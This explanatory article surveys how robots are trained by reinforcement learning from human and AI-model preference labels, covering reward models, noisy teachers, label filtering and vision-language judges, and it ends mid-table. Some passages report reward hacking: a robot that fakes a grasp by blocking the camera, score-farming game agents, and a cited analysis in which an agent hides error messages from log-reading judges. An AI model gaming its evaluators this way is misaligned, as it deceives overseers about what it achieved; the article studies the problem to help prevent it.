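# Combining AI-generated and human feedback to train robots by reinforcement learning

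## How a robot learns from comparisons and scores

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more on later attempts. A robot's reward can come from a formula written by a programmer, from people who judge what the robot did, or from an AI model that judges in their place. Some researchers now combine human and AI judgements, mainly because human ones are slow and expensive to collect. Both sources make mistakes, though, and a robot that practises for a million steps on a mistaken reward can learn the mistake as thoroughly as the task. The benefit of combining them therefore depends on whether their mistakes add up, cancel out or occur separately.

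A robot arm learning to open a drawer receives an observation at each step, such as a camera image or the positions of its joints and the handle, and chooses an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, and a rollout is one attempt at the task from start to end. Each action receives a reward r, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount γ, often 0.99, makes late rewards count slightly less than early ones. The reward is the only part of this procedure that carries information about what people want the arm to do with the drawer.

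### Why people avoid writing the reward by hand

A reward of 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise is the obvious choice, but it gives an untrained arm almost nothing to learn from. The arm moves at random and almost never opens the drawer, so nearly every rollout earns zero. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the video game NetHack, where winning is easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Researchers used the game score instead, and many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

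For drawers, programmers usually add partial credit. The DrawerWorld benchmark, from *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), rewards the arm for bringing its gripper near the object, then adds a bonus that depends on the object's remaining distance to the goal, scaled by two hand-set constants, 1000 and 0.01. The printed formula lacks a minus sign, presumably by mistake, so an arm trained on it would learn to move the object away from the goal. Harder versions of the task need more terms. In *HANDFUL* (2026), the reward for a simulated robot hand that pulls a drawer while holding a block has seven weighted terms. It also has a rule that fixes the credit for approaching the handle at its maximum once the drawer starts to move, because the terms would otherwise conflict.

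These choices strongly affect what a robot learns. Much of the research on learned rewards uses Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm. Its hand-written rewards were changed at some point without documentation. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) ran the same algorithms on both versions. One of them, PaCo, succeeded 26.2% of the time across ten tasks with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. A reward can also be easy to learn from but wrong. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that a simulated walker earned the maximum score on a standard benchmark while walking on one leg. With a physical robot, engineers must also measure the quantities in the formula, and they have fitted accelerometers to doors and pointed thermal cameras at poured liquids to do so.

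### From a comparison to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. They showed people two clips of behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which was better. Each answer is a preference label. They used the labels to train a reward model, a neural network that scores every step of behaviour, and then trained the policy to raise that score.

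The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into ratings. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over all steps of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training fits the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a single label, this loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. A tie counts as half a label for each answer.

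Suppose that in clip A the gripper hooks the handle and the drawer slides a little, and in clip B the gripper hovers above the handle. The current reward model's scores add up to 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, so P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap between the clips' scores; at a gap of 2 the loss would be 0.13. If the person picks B by mistake, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a pull 2.7 times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). The higher the probability the reward model gave to the right answer, the harder a wrong label pulls. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from any one label at about 3.0, although real human errors are more patterned than this assumes.

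When clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the score of every step doesn't change any prediction of which clip will be preferred. Preference labels therefore determine only the differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes the same point about language models, which use the same formula. A reward model trained on these labels can rank two clips, but no particular score indicates that, for example, a drawer is open.

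The formula also gives every step of a clip equal weight, while people tend to judge by striking moments. *Preference Transformer* (2023) tested a version with learned weights, using labels its own authors provided. In simulated mazes, training with this version gave an average score of 49, compared with 20 for the standard model and 59 for the benchmark's true reward. On simulated arm tasks, the learned weights made little difference (75 against 73, with 79 for the true reward), so the simple sum is probably good enough for a drawer task.

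### The PEBBLE loop

PEBBLE is the algorithm on which several later robot experiments build. Its steps, with the settings for Meta-World's drawer-opening task, are these.

1. **Explore.** Clips of an untrained policy all look like twitching, and a teacher can learn little from comparing them. The arm therefore starts by seeking variety: for a while its only reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and a near neighbour among the states it has already visited.
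2. **Compare.** Every 4,800 steps the algorithm draws 128 pairs of ten-step segments from the stored experience, favouring pairs for which the reward model's prediction is close to a coin toss. A teacher labels each pair.
3. **Fit the reward model.** Three small networks train on all the labels so far with the cross-entropy loss.
4. **Relabel.** The stored experience still carries scores from older versions of the reward model. The algorithm overwrites all of them with scores from the new one, so that old experience remains usable.
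5. **Update the policy.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, improves the policy on the relabelled experience. The arm acts with the improved policy, stores what happens, and in time returns to step 2.

On six simulated manipulation tasks, including drawer opening, the loop did as well as Soft Actor-Critic with the benchmark's own reward, but it needed many labels. The budgets for drawer opening were 25,000 and 50,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, 25,000 comparisons would take between 21 and 35 hours of unbroken work.

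The labels came from a scripted teacher rather than people. This is a program that adds up the simulator's true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. The PEBBLE researchers also served as human trainers, teaching simpler behaviors such as a backflip or walking on both legs with 50 to 200 comparisons. A scripted teacher needs the very reward that the method is meant to do without, so it is useful for testing the method but not for applying it in practice. Experimenters use it because it is fast and because they can check the trained policy against the true reward.

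A scripted teacher is also an unrealistically good judge. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built faulty versions in *B-Pref*. One flips 10% of its labels at random, so its errors are equally likely in either direction and unrelated to what the behaviour looks like. Another gives more weight to the end of a segment, as a forgetful viewer might, which is a systematic error because it misjudges the same kind of behaviour every time. Both PEBBLE and an older algorithm often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong labels. The *Preference Transformer* experiments also found high rates of disagreement between human and scripted teachers on every task, partly because the script did not account for the robot's direction. A result with a scripted teacher is best read as an upper estimate of what the same number of human labels would achieve.

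### Scores, and the AI models that give them

Instead of making comparisons, a person or an AI model can give one score at the end of an attempt, either a plain success mark or a grade. Such scores take little effort to give and are fairly unambiguous, but they don't show which of a hundred steps went wrong. Per-frame progress scores help locate the error by assigning a number to each camera image. In *DenseReward* (2026), the number runs from 0 to 1, rises as the robot reaches for, grasps and moves the object, and drops when the gripper misses or the object falls.

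Dense scores are harder to label well. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common automatic method, which labels later frames of a successful demonstration as further along. This assumes that progress increases steadily with time, so an arm that pauses at the handle earns credit for waiting. Comparisons are easier to collect because they don't require a calibrated scale, but someone still has to convert them into a reward.

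Two kinds of AI model produce these judgements. An embedding model has one network for images and one for text, each turning its input into a list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how well a picture matches a sentence such as "open the drawer", and can be used directly as the reward. A vision-language model (VLM) is far larger and takes images together with a written question, which it answers in text. An experimenter can show it two pictures, ask which shows the drawer closer to open, and use the answer as a preference label.

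Embedding models are fast but crude. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes their scores as often noisy, inconsistent and sensitive to the wording of the task. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) measured under 0.009 seconds per judgement for an embedding model and about 5 seconds for the VLM Gemini-Pro-1.5. At those rates, 25,000 comparisons take the embedding model under four minutes and the VLM nearly 35 hours. This VLM was therefore no faster per query than Christiano's contractors. It saves human labour, but each query costs money.

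### Proxy rewards and the KL penalty

Whatever its source, the reward used in training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. A reward model may judge ordinary clips well and still give high scores to odd behaviour that no label covered, and training pushes the policy towards any behaviour that scores highly. Dharna and colleagues connect this danger to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the result people want stops improving or gets worse. Harm can also occur alongside real improvement. In the drawer task of *CriticHack* (2026), training on AI rewards increased both successes and wrong-object failures (the right action on the wrong object).

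PEBBLE collects labels throughout training, which partly protects against the policy exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. When the policy finds a strange way to score highly, clips of that behavior can come up for comparison. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh labels of this kind prevented such exploitation. A reward model that is frozen during training lacks this safeguard.

The usual safeguard in language models is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the policy it started from, π₀, and training maximises

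expected reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the constant τ sets the price of moving. Imagine a starting policy that reaches for the upper and the lower of two drawers equally often, and a trained one that reaches for the upper drawer 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, and the charge is the same whether or not the upper drawer was the right one. The penalty limits how far the policy can follow a bad reward, at the cost of limiting how far it can follow a good one. PEBBLE has no such term, and a policy that starts from nothing has little worth staying close to. The penalty makes more sense for robots that begin with a competent policy.

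### Three ways to combine people and AI

The AI model can replace human judges altogether. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a VLM compares pairs of images against a written goal and supplies every preference label, in a loop much like PEBBLE's. People only write the goal, so any errors in the labels come from the VLM, and there are no human labels to check them against.

People and the AI model can also divide the labelling. In Ghosh and colleagues' method, an embedding model labels the pairs, and a filter sends a limited number of doubtful ones to a more reliable judge, either a person or a VLM, whose label is used instead. The weakness is that the filter can miss pairs the embedding model got wrong, and those labels are never corrected.

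One source can also learn from the other's labels. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists reward models of this type: people score recorded rollouts or mark the moment of success, a VLM trains on these labels, and the VLM then scores new rollouts. Ghosh and colleagues partly do this too, by retraining the embedding model on the better judge's answers. Errors can then pass from one source to the other. If the people who labelled the recordings consistently mistook a nearly closed drawer for an open one, the VLM may learn to do the same, and comparing its scores with their labels will not reveal the shared error.

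## What goes wrong when people do the judging

People were good enough teachers for simulated robots, at least on tasks that a viewer can follow on a screen. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew nothing about the method, gave them a sentence or two about each task and asked them to compare clips. The eight simulated tasks included running, swimming and balancing a pole, and each used 700 human comparisons. The resulting policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the benchmark's own reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as labels from an error-free scripted teacher. An author did the labelling for two of the tasks, and each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

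Human labels worked better than scripted ones on one task, which involved a four-legged robot. Contractors were told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided the policy better than the benchmark's own small bonus for staying upright. Human labels also worked better in the driving game Enduro, where contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. On most of the other Atari games, human labels did as well as scripted ones or slightly worse. The researchers collected 5,500 human labels per game, and these often did about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Possible reasons were mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that bunched the labels in a few parts of the game. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard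 to follow.

The researchers also removed the usual penalty for large motor torques from the robot tasks, because people judging clips of the robot can't see torque.

### A grasp that only looked real

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. The post doesn't report how many labels were wrong before anyone noticed.

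From that camera position a false grasp looked like a real one, so the judges were wrong without being careless. Collecting fresh labels during training protects against a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar behaviour, but it would not have helped here, because the reward model had predicted the judges' answers correctly. More labels based on the same camera view would have confirmed its scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses such cases theoretically, using the example of a software agent whose judges see only a log file. Under some conditions, the agent's best-scoring policy is to hide the error messages.

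### What each kind of faulty teacher costs

To measure the damage from human error, researchers need judges whose errors they control. Lee and colleagues built scripted teachers for B-Pref, each with one fault. One flips 10% of its labels. Another is short-sighted and gives a step ten before the end of a clip about a third as much weight as the last step. Two others sometimes decline to choose. The skipping teacher skips a pair if both clips are poor, meaning that neither clip's total reward reaches a tenth of the current policy's average over the same number of steps. The tying teacher declares a tie if the two clips' total rewards differ by less than that amount.

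Another teacher chooses its answers with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later trained PEBBLE with most of these teachers and with higher rates of random error. The table gives their average results over five runs, as scores out of 1,000 for the two walking tasks and success rates for the two arm tasks.

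| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Calls ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| 10% wrong | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| 20% wrong | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| 30% wrong | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

The hammer results varied so much between runs, often by 30 to 45 percentage points, that the differences in the upper rows mean little. Elsewhere the pattern is fairly clear. Ties and skips did no harm and may have helped, probably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the reward model to treat a trivial difference as a real one. Wrong labels did serious harm, and on the button task most of it appeared as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 20%.

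Short-sightedness is a systematic error, but it reduced performance by only 13% on Walker and hardly at all on the button task. A walker that is upright at the end of a clip was usually upright earlier too, so the short-sighted teacher still picks the better clip most of the time. It wouldn't do so as reliably on a task in which an arm can knock over a cup and then finish neatly.

### Why random errors are the milder kind

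Suppose that a careful judge prefers clip A to clip B with probability p, and that some accident flips each label with probability e, whatever the clips look like. The recorded label favours A if the judge preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the judge preferred B and a flip did occur:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

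If the flip rate e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so q and p lie on the same side of one half. The better clip still wins most of the recorded comparisons, but by a smaller margin. A preference of 0.90 becomes 0.82 with 10% flips, 0.66 with 30% and 0.58 with 40%. For a close pair, the number of labels needed to tell which clip is better grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². That is 1.6 times as many labels as with no flips when 10% are flipped, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

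The same formula covers inattention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. Half of the random labels are correct, so an annotator who stops paying attention on 40% of pairs has the same effect as flipping 20% of the labels. That rate is realistic for text, since the paper cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

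Random flips also shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. When 30% of labels are flipped, a true gap of 1 between two clips looks like 0.37, and a true gap of 4 looks like 0.81. The clips stay in the same order, but the larger gap now looks only about twice the smaller one instead of four times. This matters when a policy must choose between a small, certain gain and a large, uncertain one.

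PEBBLE collapsed with 20% of labels wrong, even though the formula preserves the order, because the formula describes the average over many labels. PEBBLE almost never collects two labels for the same pair, so its reward model has to average over similar pairs. A neural network with a few thousand labels can memorise individual mistakes instead. With 30% of labels wrong, doubling the number of labels from 10,000 to 20,000 only raised success on the button task from 18% to 22%.

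### Filtering out the wrong labels

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, RIME, tries to find the wrong labels. It relies on an observation from other areas of machine learning that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A reward model that has learned the pattern should therefore give a wrong label a low probability. RIME calculates −ln of the probability for each label and keeps the labels that score below a threshold, which changes during training. It discards those above the threshold unless they score over 6.9, a probability of less than about one in a thousand, in which case it reverses the label and uses it. Ghosh and colleagues use the same filter in their hybrid system.

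The filter works well against random errors. With 10,000 labels on the button task, RIME succeeded 99.9% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong, 92% at 20% and 39% at 30%. Doubling the number of labels at 30% raised success to 80%, so the extra labels helped here, as the formula predicts. Training failed at 40% wrong labels for a simulated running robot and at 45% for Walker, even with ten times as many labels.

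The same paper includes a small test with real people. Five students from unrelated subjects, told only that a simulated one-legged robot should do backflips, each gave 100 labels. Nearly 40% of these labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. With RIME, the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips, and it did clearly better than with PEBBLE.

This result is odd if the students' 40% error rate came from random mistakes. RIME had failed on the running robot with 10,000 labels when the same share were flipped at random. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the students' disagreements were probably less damaging than random errors. Many may have concerned pairs that were nearly equal, and others may not have been errors at all. The error rate was measured against a hand-written backflip reward from the 2017 project, so it partly reflects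 a difference in taste. OpenAI described the flip that its own hand-written reward produced as "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from human labels.

### Why a systematic error has no such protection

Now suppose that the judges never slip but see some behaviour as better than it is. Write R for the true score of a clip and b for the amount by which its appearance flatters it. The judges then prefer A with probability

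P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(R(A) + b(A)) − (R(B) + b(B))])).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with R + b in place of R. A reward model trained on these labels converges on R + b, and more labels only make its estimate of b more precise. Its predictions match the judges' answers as well as any model's could, so the problem doesn't show up in the training loss.

If a real grasp has a true score of 3 and no flattery, and a false grasp has a true score of 0 and a flattery of 4, the judges prefer the false grasp 73% of the time. The e in the earlier formula now depends on the pair, and for pairs like this one it exceeds one half, which reverses the order.

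A low overall error rate can hide a systematic error. If only one pair in twenty compares a false grasp with a real one, and the judges label every other pair correctly, fewer than 4% of all labels are wrong. PEBBLE coped with 10% wrong labels on the button task, but those errors were random. These errors all favour the false grasp, which the policy can learn to perform.

A filter like RIME's, which discards labels whose surprise exceeds a threshold, could make matters worse. In this example, the minority of judges who recognise the false grasp give correct labels with a surprise of 1.31. RIME's threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on the button task. At either value, the filter would discard the correct labels and keep the wrong ones.

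Errors are therefore safe if people are right more often than wrong on every kind of pair, which a low average error rate doesn't guarantee. Each pair then keeps its order, even if the errors aren't purely random and people make far more of them on some kinds of pair than on others.

### Errors that depend on what the behaviour looks like

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested this middle ground in simulation. They trained RIME on three walking and running tasks with 10% to 40% of labels wrong. At each error rate, they varied which labels were wrong. Some teachers erred on pairs that looked alike, some on pairs that differed greatly in motor torque, and some on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally.

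With 40% of the labels wrong on the running task, RIME scored 309 when the errors were random and 2 when they fell on the pairs the reward model was least certain about. The likely reason is how RIME filters labels. When the reward model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance, either label has a surprise of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. This is just under the lower of the two thresholds above, so the label passes the filter whether it is right or wrong.

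On Walker, by contrast, errors confined to the most similar clips did less harm than random errors at the same rate (360 against 120). Similar clips usually deserve similar scores, so confusing them does little harm. Across all three tasks, patterned errors did more harm than random ones in 83% of the comparisons at the 10% level, although the spread between runs was often large. Filtering was not a reliable solution either. On the running task, RIME did not perform best in 94% of the settings when compared with three algorithms that have no filter.

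These teachers were still scripted, and they erred by reversing correct labels. None consistently favored a particular look, as the judges of the false grasp in effect did, so the experiments probably understate the effect of a consistent bias. Li and colleagues leave studies with real users to future work. Other researchers still use the older scheme. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) imitates human mistakes with B-Pref's method of injecting noise, at levels that alter 16% and 28% of the labels.

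People may also be unable to choose between two behaviors of similar quality. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) point out in *DAPPER* that a person comparing two gaits of a legged robot may have no clear preference if both are equally good or similarly bad, and a pair without a preference yields no label.

Such pairs waste the judges' effort, particularly in loops like PEBBLE's, which favour pairs where the reward model's prediction is uncertain. This worked better than picking pairs at random in B-Pref's tests on Quadruped, but the judge there was a script, which can compare two nearly identical clips by adding up their rewards. A person can't do that. Kadokawa and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict which pairs people can tell apart, and ask about those more often. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a fixed collection of recorded behaviour.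 It trains a network to place clips far apart if earlier labels separated them clearly, then picks pairs that lie far apart for labelling. On a simulated drawer-opening task, with a scripted teacher that declined to judge close pairs, this raised the success rate to 84%, compared with 50% for a standard reward model and 99% for training on the true reward.

Most of this evidence comes from scripted teachers. One exception is *Residual Reward Models* (2025), in which five volunteers compared clips of a robot, with each clip's true total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. These choices were right, and the benchmark's reward wrong, if the robot's owner wants graceful movement. If the owner only wants the job done, most of the volunteers made the same systematic error, and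 hiring more people like them would not average it out.

Agreement between annotators is much stronger evidence against random errors than against systematic ones. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a collection of robot failures with labels for what went wrong, two people who independently reviewed the same attempts agreed 92.5% of the time. That suggests few random errors, since two people seldom make the same one by chance. They could still share systematic errors, because two people watching the same video can miss the same thing.

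## An AI model labels every comparison: RL-VLM-F

*RL-VLM-F* kept PEBBLE's loop almost unchanged but replaced the scripted teacher with a VLM. The 2024 paper used Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, which newer models have long since surpassed, so its results now matter mainly as the baseline that later researchers tried to beat.

For the drawer task, the labelling works like this.

1. **Store pictures.** The arm practises with the current reward while the simulator saves an image of the scene after each step.
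2. **Draw pairs.** Every 4,000 steps, the algorithm picks 40 random pairs of images. Each "clip" is a single image, so the judge sees where the drawer ended up but not how it got there.
3. **Ask for an analysis.** The VLM receives both images and the goal, "to open the drawer". It describes each image and any difference between them that matters for the goal.
4. **Ask for a label.** A second prompt contains the VLM's own analysis and asks for one number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the analysis is unsure or finds no difference.
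5. **Fit the reward model.** The algorithm discards the −1 pairs and continues with the rest as PEBBLE does.

Only the sentence describing the goal changes from task to task. The written analysis seems to help, since asking for the label without it lowered performance on three of the four tasks where the researchers tried this.

The reward model learned from images, but the policy received the exact positions of the gripper and the objects from the simulator. The experiments therefore tested whether a VLM can supply a reward, not whether a robot can learn a task from camera images alone.

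### Results in simulation

All seven tasks were simulated. The easiest was balancing a pole on a cart. Three came from Meta-World: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The other three were folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. RL-VLM-F did better than every other automatic reward on all seven. It also matched or beat labels from the benchmark's own reward on every task except folding the cloth.

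RL-VLM-F beat the benchmark's labels on the task of pushing a cube into a hole. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's reward is at fault, because it gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

The paper reports learning curves rather than a table of success rates, but Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) reran the method in *CoRe* and reported success rates. They used a newer VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 5,000 labels. The method succeeded 100% of the time on the drawer, 80% on the ball and 58% on the cube. On four Meta-World tasks not in the original paper, it succeeded 73% of the time at hammering a nail, 72% at turning a dial, 15% at inserting a peg and 0% at pressing a button. It probably failed at the button task because a pressed button looks too much like an unpressed one in a single image.

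### Where the VLM's labels go wrong

The RL-VLM-F paper sorts image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differ in true task progress. As that difference shrank, the VLM made more errors and returned −1 more often. The trend was clearest for the pole, the drawer and the ball. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

Ni and colleagues later made the same measurement across ten tasks. For single images, the VLM labeled 41.6% of pairs correctly and 15.6% wrongly, and gave no preference for 42.8%. After the undecided pairs are discarded, about 27% of the labels used for training are wrong.

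It is surprising that RL-VLM-F works with such a high error rate, because PEBBLE's success on the button task fell to 22% when a scripted teacher made 20% of its labels wrong at random. The VLM's errors are probably less harmful because they fall mostly on pairs that are nearly equal, and because the algorithm discards many of the doubtful pairs.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the less reliably the VLM ranks two images, the smaller the gap between their fitted scores. Suppose it picks the wider-open drawer in 95% of comparisons when the openings differ by ten centimetres, and in 60% when they differ by one. The fitted gaps are then ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.4. The reward therefore rises a lot over long distances, but so little over short ones that noise can reverse it. The learned rewards roughly fit this pattern. They had many small dips along a successful demonstration,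 but in the drawer and ball tasks they still peaked where the task was most complete.

None of these measurements separates random errors from systematic ones.

### Matching an image to a sentence

An embedding model can provide a reward without labels. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training a simulated humanoid with CLIP, an embedding model from OpenAI. At every step, the reward was the similarity between the rendered image and a short description of the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, but failed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. Larger CLIP models gave much better rewards, and the humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest one.

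This approach does badly on manipulation. In Ni and colleagues' rerun, policies trained with the CLIP reward averaged 4.8% across seven Meta-World tasks and never opened the drawer. A drawer that has moved three centimetres changes a small part of the image and few captions would record it, whereas a kneeling body fills the picture and is something captions mention. The similarity score also depends on everything else in view, such as textures and lighting.

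RL-VLM-F used a much larger model than CLIP, so its advantage over CLIP doesn't prove that comparisons are better than scores. The researchers therefore asked the same VLM, the same number of times, to score single images from 0 to 1. This did worse than comparisons on every task. For the drawer, the resulting reward model gave zero everywhere, probably because the VLM had scored almost every image 0. A VLM may score a drawer open by two centimetres and one open by five both as 0 because both are failures, but a comparison can still show which is closer to success.

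### Showing the VLM more of the movement

A single image can't show whether the robot took a direct path or knocked something over on the way. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) drew the gripper's path on the final image as a line that darkens from start to finish. For attempts with nearly identical endings, this raised GPT-4o's label accuracy from 68% to 84%.

VARP also adds a term to the reward model's training loss, λ × E[−R(τ)], where R(τ) is the total learned reward of a rollout τ by the current policy and λ sets the term's strength. Singh and colleagues intend this to stop the reward model from overvaluing unsuccessful behaviour. On its own, however, the term raises the learned reward for whatever the policy currently does, good or bad, and only the preference labels counteract this.

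On three simulated Meta-World tasks, the success rate rose from below 50% with ordinary VLM labels to around 80% with both changes. The researchers tested the extra term separately only with a scripted teacher, so its contribution to this gain is unclear. In that test, it made training more stable and reduced their measure of reward misalignment from 0.35 to 0.15.

Ni and colleagues showed the VLM three frames from each segment instead of one. Correct labels rose from 41.6% to 51.5%, while wrong labels barely changed, from 15.6% to 15.0%. The extra frames mostly turned undecided pairs into correct labels.

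Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, collected two judgements of each pair, one from a VLM given selected frames and one from a language model given the recorded positions and actions as numbers. Each model could miss details that the other detected. In one pair of attempts to open a door, the VLM detected that the gripper had touched the hinge side, which the language model missed. In another pair, both attempts failed and looked alike, but the language model identified that the gripper had moved steadily towards the handle in one of them.

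PRIMT asks each question several times, varying the order of the two attempts, and takes a majority vote. If the VLM and the language model then disagree, a set of weighted rules favours the VLM when the attempts look very different and the language model when they differ in how jerkily the robot moved. If neither model is confident, PRIMT records no preference for the pair. These rules matter because giving one model all the images and numbers at once worked poorly.

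In simulation, PRIMT performed 68% to 117% better than RL-VLM-F, depending on the benchmark. On a harder task, in which two arms fit a peg into a hole, it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 33% for RL-VLM-F and 78% for a scripted teacher. Wang and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical Kinova arm, which lifted a block in 7 of 10 attempts and stacked one in 6 of 10. With an earlier method that uses only language models, the arm lifted a block in 4 attempts and stacked one in 2.

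Better labels explain only part of this gain. PRIMT also has a language model write programs that produce 200 example attempts before training, and later has it make slightly worse copies of good attempts so that the reward model can learn which step mattered. Without those copies, final performance dropped considerably. Both judges were GPT-4o. Combining them therefore helps when images or numbers lack some information, but is less likely to help when GPT-4o misunderstands the task.

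Wang and colleagues put the cost of AI models at about $120 for a Meta-World task, and estimate that 20,000 human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000. Their performance figures for "human" labels come from a scripted teacher, though, so they don't show how PRIMT would compare with using labels from real people.

### Training the policy directly on the labels

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* presents PLARE, which has no reward model. It learns from a fixed set of recordings, and the policy's own action probabilities take the place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The score of a segment A is

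S(A) = α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action aₜ in situation sₜ, and α is a scaling constant. Training therefore makes the actions in the preferred segment more probable than those in the other one. (The full formula also scales the rejected segment's score by a second constant.)

In simulation, the researchers used 2,500 recorded attempts, about half of them successful, and had Gemini compare 10,000 pairs of segments. PLARE succeeded 70.0% of the time on average over four tasks. The average success rate was 61.7% with RL-VLM-F's reward model trained on the same labels, 59.5% with the CLIP reward, and 51.9% when the robot simply imitated the recordings. CLIP comes much closer to RL-VLM-F here than in Ni and colleagues' rerun, probably because the robot has less to learn from the reward when so many of the recorded attempts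 succeed.

The researchers also measured how many of Gemini's labels were right and trained the same kind of policy on labels from the benchmark's true reward.

| Task | Pairs judged equal | Correct labels among the rest | Success with VLM labels | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 3% | 70% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Cube into hole | 11% | 69% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Door | 10% | 70% | 70.9% | 85.0% |
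| Plate into goal | 36% | 81% | 58.7% | 57.0% |

Label accuracy was nearly the same for the drawer, the door and the cube, but the wrong labels lowered success by about 2 percentage points on the drawer, 14 on the door and 18 on the cube. The difference probably comes from which pairs the VLM got wrong, although the paper doesn't break the errors down by type.

The researchers then tried two tasks on a physical Sawyer arm, picking up a banana and opening a drawer, with 100 recorded attempts and 1,000 comparisons. PLARE did best and RL-VLM-F also learned both tasks, while the CLIP reward failed completely. The drawer test may have been unfair to CLIP, because the paper lists its description of that task as "the door of the safe is opened". This may be a misprint, though, and CLIP also failed on the banana, for which its description was correct.

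### Combining labels with reward code

CoRe adds two rewards together. A language model writes the first as a short program that uses quantities such as the distance from the cube to the hole. The second comes from a reward model that is trained on the VLM's comparisons of short videos and can capture what the program leaves out.

The language model writes four candidate programs at a time. Earlier systems trained a policy with each candidate and kept the one that completed the task most often. This method can choose a bad program for the hammer task, because a program that rewards only progress on the nail may teach the robot to hit the nail with the handle. During training, CoRe keeps the program that agrees with the most VLM labels, which is also much faster than training a policy with each candidate. The table shows success rates in simulation, averaged over three runs.

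| Task | CLIP | RL-VLM-F | Code alone | Reward model alone | CoRe |
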